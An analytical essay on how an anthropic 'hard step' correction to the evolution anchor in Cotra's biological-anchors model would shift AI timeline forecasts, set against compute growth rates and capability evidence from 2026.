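Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution since the first nervous systems, and has 25% confidence in SIA and 75% in SSA. For simplicity, they make no correction under SIA. Under SSA, they start with a 50% probability of a hard step, which they think could have happened at any time since the first brains. Taking into account when humans appeared lowers that probability to 26%, assuming that Earth has a billion habitable years left. The overall probability of a hard step is therefore 0.75 × 0.26, or about 20%.

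By definition, a hard step takes longer on average than the habitable window of about 5.5 billion years. That window is roughly ten times the 600 million years that Cotra's estimate covers, so the correction is at least one order of magnitude. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed average waits of up to 10^10 billion years, which would make the correction about ten orders of magnitude. The forecaster treats every order of magnitude between these limits as equally likely.

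| Computation needed (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10^41 | 80% |
| 10^42 to 3 × 10^46 | 10% |
| 3 × 10^46 to 10^51 | 10% |

The median is still 10^41 FLOP, but a few enormous values raise the mean to about 10^49. A forecaster who replaced the whole range with its mean would therefore greatly exaggerate the correction.

The probability of a hard step depends heavily on when the step first became possible. The overall probability falls from 20% to about 11% if the step required an early mammal's brain, and to below 0.5% if it required an ape's. The largest possible correction depends instead on the longest wait the forecaster allows. Lowering that limit from 10^10 billion years to 1,000 billion would reduce the top of the range from 10^51 FLOP to about 10^44.

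## Measuring how much the forecast moves

Adding six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor can move a forecast a decade later or only a few weeks later, depending on how fast developers' computing resources grow and how much weight the forecast gives to evolution. Cotra's 2020 model illustrates both effects, although forecasters have since moved to newer evidence.

### From a requirement to a date

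Cotra compared the computation needed to train a transformative model using 2020 algorithms with the effective compute developers use. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25. In Cotra's forecast, transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the requirement.

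Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra estimated it in six ways:

- The lifetime anchor uses the computation a human brain performs while growing up.
- Three neural network anchors extrapolate from the cost of training existing models. They assume short, medium and long training tasks.
- The genome anchor uses the amount of information in the human genome.
- The evolution anchor uses the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution.

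The length of a training task matters because a model needs a huge number of attempts. If a model uses the same amount of computation every second, a million attempts at a one-hour task take 3,600 times as much computation as a million attempts at a one-second task. Karnofsky points out that developers may be able to avoid much of this computation. For example, a model that has learned to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step.

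Cotra gave each anchor a weight, including 10% for evolution, and combined them into one probability distribution. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of that distribution that falls below the effective compute available by then. Karnofsky reports this chance as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The neural network anchors account for most of this forecast.

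### Converting orders of magnitude into years

If effective compute starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of years it takes to reach *C* is:

log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀) / log₁₀(*g*)

The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Data from Epoch AI put actual growth at 10.7-fold a year.

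| Annual growth | Years from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP | Date | Extra years to 10^47 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 32 | 2052 | 11 | 2063 |
| 10.7 times | 17 | 2037 | 6 | 2043 |

Each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under a year at the faster one. Faster growth therefore brings the date forward and shortens the delay from any correction.

### Why a 10% weight makes the correction small

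A simplified version of Cotra's model shows what happens when evolution is only one of several anchors. In this version, the evolution anchor is a bell curve centred on 10^41 FLOP with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, about as wide as Cotra's. The other anchors together form a bell curve centred on 10^36 with a standard deviation of three, and the numbers for this second curve are illustrative. With 10% of the weight on evolution, the median requirement is 10^36.3 FLOP, close to the 10^36.5 that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses as a rough central estimate from Cotra's work.

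The table shows what happens to the median when the centre of the evolution anchor moves from 10^41 to 10^47.

| Weight on evolution | Median requirement before (FLOP) | Median requirement after (FLOP) | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10^36.1 | 10^36.1 | 3 weeks | 12 days |
| 10% | 10^36.3 | 10^36.4 | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 10^37.9 | 10^40.1 | 4 years | 2 years |
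| 100% | 10^41 | 10^47 | 11 years | 6 years |

When the evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, the median hardly moves because most of the anchor's probability was already above it, and pushing that probability higher doesn't change the median. Even an infinite evolution anchor would delay the median by only about three months at the slower rate. A forecaster who rejects SIA and worries that evolution's chance of success could be arbitrarily small can therefore keep almost the same median date.

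The late part of the forecast changes much more. At a weight of 10%, the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^45 FLOP rises from about 2% to 7%. The 95th percentile of the requirement rises from 10^42.6 to 10^47 FLOP, which adds eight years at the slower rate.

These figures assume that the full correction of six orders of magnitude is certain. In the earlier worked example, the forecaster gave any correction only a 20% probability and put its size between one and ten orders of magnitude. Putting that range into this model at a weight of 10% delays the median by about two weeks.

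An error that affects every anchor moves the forecast far more than an error in the evolution anchor alone. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) criticizes Cotra's estimates for spanning about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP while all relying on one fairly narrow estimate of the brain's computation. If that shared estimate were 1,000 times too low, all six anchors would rise by three orders of magnitude. The median would then move by more than five years at the slower rate, over 20 times as far as it moves when the evolution anchor alone rises by six orders of magnitude.

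### Using evolution as an upper bound

Some forecasters use the evolution anchor to set the latest date they consider plausible. Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that people who are more sceptical about transformative AI may prefer estimates near this bound. The correction applies in full to these forecasts. If the bound rises from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP, the latest plausible date becomes 11 years later at the slower rate or 6 years later at the faster one.

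The bound can also affect the median if a forecaster uses it to set a range. A forecaster who knows only that the requirement is between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, and treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, has a median of 10^33.5. Raising the top of the range to 10^47 moves the median to 10^36.5, a delay of about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster. *GATE* has a similar range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, so a correction to the evolution anchor could matter more there than in Cotra's own model.

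A forecaster who uses the bound this way should give the correction as a range too. With the probabilities from the earlier worked example, the latest date has an 80% chance of not moving. At the slower rate, it has a 10% chance of moving by about ten years or more.

### Why neither growth rate can continue indefinitely

Both rates combine higher spending on each training run, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The 10.7 figure also includes longer training runs. It combines 3.6 times more computation each year with algorithms that are 3 times more efficient, so Cotra's total rate of 3.6 happens to equal the actual growth in computation alone.

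Spending would reach a limit first. Suppose a training run cost $5 million in 2020, hardware becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, and runs don't get longer. If computation keeps growing by 3.6 times a year until effective compute reaches 10^41 FLOP in 2037, the final run will cost about $75 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output.

Companies also need time to make chips and build data centres. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You considers increasing computing capacity tenfold every year unrealistic, and calls even a fivefold increase ambitious.

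Better algorithms might make up for slower hardware growth, but some of their gains depend on larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. If training runs stop growing, developers miss some of the gains from such techniques. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small when companies measure progress every few months, but it could accumulate over the decades needed to reach 10^41 FLOP.

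Growth can also speed up for a time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. AI that helps with research could speed up progress further.

A forecaster can allow for these limits by using different growth rates for different periods. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 each year until 2030 and then doubles each year. It would reach about 10^33.3 FLOP in 2030 and 10^41 in about 2056. Growing by another six orders of magnitude would then take 20 years, rather than 6 at the faster rate. The correction to the evolution anchor therefore matters most to forecasters who expect growth to slow before AI becomes transformative.

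### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about much of what happened after 2020, including the importance of computing power and the huge growth in spending. But by 2026 he no longer found a median date in the 2050s plausible. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data suggest about 200%.

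Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the best program in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the best program in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly optimize a program for a simple test, but nobody yet had a transformative model to improve. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part.

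Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on the task. According to Alexander, the image test was easy and researchers had already made the obvious improvements on it, while the most advanced AI still had much more room to improve. Replacing 30% with 200% in Cotra's forecast raises growth in effective compute from a factor of 3.6 a year to about 8.3. On a logarithmic scale, that closes about three quarters of the gap to 10.7. Using the image study's 70% without reducing it would have given only about 4.7.

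A separate check gives a similar result. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed very little to the error. Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor for a human-sized brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days. He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of 10^41, but correcting this would not change his conclusions.

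### Criticisms that bear on the evolution anchor

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method. He distrusted the biological estimates and expected researchers to discover new kinds of AI that would make those estimates irrelevant. Alexander replies that this had not happened by 2026, and that developers had continued to improve AI fairly predictably. But he credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky's criticism applies less to the evolution anchor as an upper bound, because a new method that needs less computation would make the bound less useful but still true.

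Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research accepted more of the method but considered evolutionary algorithms too inefficient to deserve much weight. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he would reduce the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. In the simplified model above, this makes the median about four months earlier at the slower growth rate. Raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude delays the median by three months, so the choice of weight matters at least as much as the correction for luck.

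Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values for how quickly computing costs would fall and algorithms would improve. Alexander suggests that using ranges might have shown how much the result depended on algorithmic progress. The original forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast mainly depended on computing costs continuing to fall. If they fall forever, developers can eventually afford any amount of computation, including enough to simulate 500 million years of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast makes background assumptions and that AI seemed likely to arrive before this trend ends. His reply works for the anchors that need less computation, but the objection is still strong against the evolution anchor, which requires extrapolating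 the trend furthest.

### AI capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Some of them were among the most capable models in the world. Their training therefore took at least 15 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor.

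Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so that comparison leaves out later improvements. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, one FLOP in 2026 is worth about 700 in 2020. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 then counts as roughly 10^29, and the gap is 12 orders of magnitude.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest estimates of the length of task that AI completes half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

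Cotra, who now works at METR, had herself expected slower progress. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised this to over 100 hours in March, after one model reached about 12 hours. The November figure is nearer to her first guess, but it comes from different and harder tasks, so it doesn't show which guess was better. She also doubts that the measure means much beyond a few weeks. People usually divide months-long projects into shorter pieces, so AI that can reliably complete the pieces might manage the whole project.

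Other evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It thought that most of the increase was probably due to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

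The METR report was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a team of the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra's view has also moved far from her 2020 forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

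Not everyone accepts these dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that performance on tests greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These tasks are much shorter than METR's November figure of 27 hours. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours in about a year, but Naam thinks it is growing more slowly.

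The same OpenAI data show rapid improvement, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will transform research in a year or two, or several years later. Even if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it will reach only about 10^31 FLOP by 2028, ten orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

### Whether evolution still adds anything

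One could conclude from this progress that forecasters no longer need evolution as a reference point. They used it in 2020 because they had little direct evidence of how much computation advanced AI would require, and now they can study systems that do much of the relevant work. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt already considered Cotra's report less informative than it had been two years earlier, because forecasters could extrapolate from the growing abilities of real systems.

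Newer forecasting methods don't rely on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding, but bases the estimate on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. Forecasters who want an upper bound can instead use Epoch AI's Direct Approach, described by Sarma and colleagues, which derives one from how neural networks improve with more training compute. None of these forecasts would change if evolution turned out to have needed six more orders of magnitude of compute.

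The main argument for keeping the evolutionary evidence is that current models, like GPT-4 before them, learned from text written by people, whose brains evolved. The gap of 12 to 15 orders of magnitude therefore doesn't show how much computation it takes to produce minds that can write such text, and it is poor evidence about whether evolution on Earth was lucky.

A critic can reply that this is irrelevant to a forecast because developers have the text and will go on using it, so they never need to produce such minds from scratch. The critic can add that developers have also moved beyond copying people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which models practise and get rewards for success. In these fields, a computer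 can check the answers, so a person doesn't have to supply an example of every solution.

The defender's best response is that some important abilities may be neither well recorded in text nor easy to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good research judgement is hard to learn from text and developers have no quick way to reward it, they may need a much longer search.

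But this search would have to be enormous before the evolution anchor became relevant. Developers could start with models that already write, program and solve mathematical problems, and people could still teach them and judge their work. Even if the search required a million times as much effective compute as a 2026 model, the total would be only about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor.

The anchor is more useful if current methods stop improving and researchers have to find intelligence by a route that depends much less on human examples. Suppose a forecaster gives this scenario a 5% probability. Within it, they would have few better ways to put bounds on the computation needed, and a correction of six orders of magnitude could delay the date by decades if growth in computing had slowed. The other 95% of the forecast would stay the same.
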